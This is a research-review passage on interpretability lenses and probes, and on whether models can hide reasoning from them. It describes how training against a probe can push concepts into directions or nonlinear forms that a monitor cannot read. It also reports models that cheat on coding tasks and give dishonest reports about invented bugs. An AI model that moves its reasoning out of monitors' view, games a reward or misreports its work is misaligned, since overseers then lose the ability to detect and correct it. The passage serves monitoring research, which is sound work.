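Neel Nanda's *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* gives a more general reason why a lens might miss some signals. A concept such as basketball is useful to many parts of a network, so it makes sense for them to share one direction for it. But if only one circuit reads what another writes, the two can use a direction of their own. A hidden step of reasoning could work this way, and a lens built from average effects on vocabulary tokens would not necessarily detect it.

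### Why current models probably don't hide their reasoning

Ordinary training scores a model only on its output, so it doesn't penalize steps that are visible through the lens and creates no pressure to conceal them. Training can still move content away from the output directions for other reasons, as Oskin's rotation experiment suggests, but a corrected lens can undo part of this shift.

Nanda suggests that training may even draw shared concepts towards readable directions. Many circuits have to use the same direction for a concept, but almost any direction would work. In some texts, the model will output the word for the concept, which favours a direction aligned with that word's token. Over many updates, this small push accumulates, while pushes in arbitrary directions cancel out. This hypothesis would explain why so many unspoken steps are readable with a tool that relies only on the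 vocabulary.

The same seems to be true of looped models. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) gives examples from two models that had to represent a concept without naming it. Partway through a loop in Ouro-2.6B, the Jacobian lens showed candidate sports while the model's text was still generic. The logit lens gave them about a tenth of the probability. In Huginn, the logit lens already showed the right word, though weakly.

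Lens studies mostly find what a lens can show, so asking a model to keep something out of view is more informative. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence without thinking about a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. It copied the sentence perfectly, but the concept reached the lens's top five tokens at some point in nearly every trial. Words beginning with "fail" also reached the top five in 93% of trials, and "damn" did in 82%. Neither appeared when the model was told to think about the concept. Milder instructions to ignore a concept worked better, but never completely. Sonnet 4.5 therefore has some control over what the lens shows, but not enough to hide a concept reliably.

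Models trained to misbehave haven't learned to hide it from the Jacobian lens either. When a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks was asked for an ordinary function that checks credit card numbers, the lens showed "fake", "secretly" and "trick" at the start of its reply. Later safety training weakened this signal without removing it, and the model still misbehaved when working as a coding agent.

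Both results come from models that were not trained to evade a lens, so they don't show what would happen if a developer used the lens's readings as a training signal.

### Training on the readings

A developer might penalize a model whenever a lens shows the word "trick" in its middle layers. The model can lower the penalty by no longer planning tricks, as the developer wants. It can lower the penalty just as much by moving the plan to directions that the lens does not read, provided later layers learn to read it there.

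In 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz called training a model on the readings of interpretability tools "The Most Forbidden Technique". He argues that developers need these tools to find out when a model misbehaves, and that such training teaches the model to defeat them. He concludes that developers should train only on the model's output. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes him at length but offers a qualified defence of the technique.

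Evidence on how often this happens comes mostly from probes. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, trained vision and language models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, to avoid unwanted concepts that a detector found in their internal states. For a language model that learns by reinforcement, the effect of the penalty has two parts. If z is the probe's score for a text, ρ(z) is the resulting cost and π is the probability that the model writes the text, the gradient of the penalty is

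average of [ρ(z) × gradient of log π] + average of [gradient of ρ(z)]

The first term makes texts with high scores less likely. The second lowers the score of a text that the model would write anyway, so it directly rewards the model for changing the internal states that the probe reads. Developers can leave out the second term by treating the score as a fixed number. In experiments on models that cheat to earn reward, including the second term badly damaged the original probe, even when the cheating stopped. The original probe stayed largely reliable when the term was left out. Leaving it out does not remove the risk, because the model's internal states still change during training.

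Fel and colleagues found three ways a probe can miss a concept. The concept can move to another direction, disappear from the layer, or remain in a form that no linear probe can read. As an example of the third, suppose a concept c is either 1 or −1 and the model stores it in two coordinates as (r, rc), where r is a random sign. The state is (1, 1) or (−1, −1) when c is 1, and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) when c is −1. Each coordinate is positive half the time whatever the value of c, so no weighted sum of the two correlates with c, but their product always equals c. The logit lens also scores each token with a weighted sum of the coordinates, so no token's score would correlate with the concept. In an image classifier, two standard methods for erasing a concept left traces of this kind, and a detector that multiplies pairs of coordinates could recover them.

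In most of the settings they tested, though, a newly trained linear probe found the concept again in the altered model, so the concept had usually moved rather than vanished. When they trained language models to be less harmful, using a direction taken from a frozen copy of the original model reduced harmful output more, for the same usefulness, than using probes that they kept updating during training. It also left the concept easier to detect.

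*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) found that training on a probe can help preserve probes' ability to detect toxicity. The study used preference training, which gives a model pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely. When a probe chose the better answer, other probes not used in training could still detect toxicity accurately, but they became much less accurate when an ordinary text classifier chose it. Fine-tuning on examples did not preserve detection in the same way, so the benefit depends on the training method. Training only on outputs can also break an internal detector, which weakens the case for a simple ban on training on probes.

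Neither study trained a model against a vocabulary lens, which could be easier to evade than a probe. If training moves a concept to a new direction, researchers with labelled examples can fit a new probe to it. They can't refit the logit lens, because the unembedding fixes its directions. They could recompute a Jacobian lens for the altered model, and it would detect the moved content as long as that content still made the model more likely to say the matching word.

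Researchers have tried training models to be more readable. Some of Oskin's models lost little quality, but in *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), the strongest pressure towards the output directions cut scores by 48% on a test of predicting a passage's last word. The same study included a learned rotation after each layer, meant to keep all layers in the same coordinates. Instead, the layers' coordinates rotated more than before, and perplexity became about ten times worse.

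Training can also change what a lens shows without using the lens's readings. Gurnee and colleagues stopped Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks, asked it to reflect on its principles, and trained it only on suitable reflections. In later tests, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" now appeared in the Jacobian lens, even though the researchers never asked the model to reflect. On a test in which an agent had invented a software bug and had to report on its work, the average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, where 1 means openly presenting the invention as real. Removing the lens directions for 176 such words brought the score back to 0.22, so the words in the lens reflected something the model was using. On a second test, of deceptive instructions hidden in a professional role, the score fell from 0.38 to 0.05, but removing the matching directions raised it only to 0.23. At least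 part of that improvement therefore came from words that were not on the list, or from changes the lens did not show.
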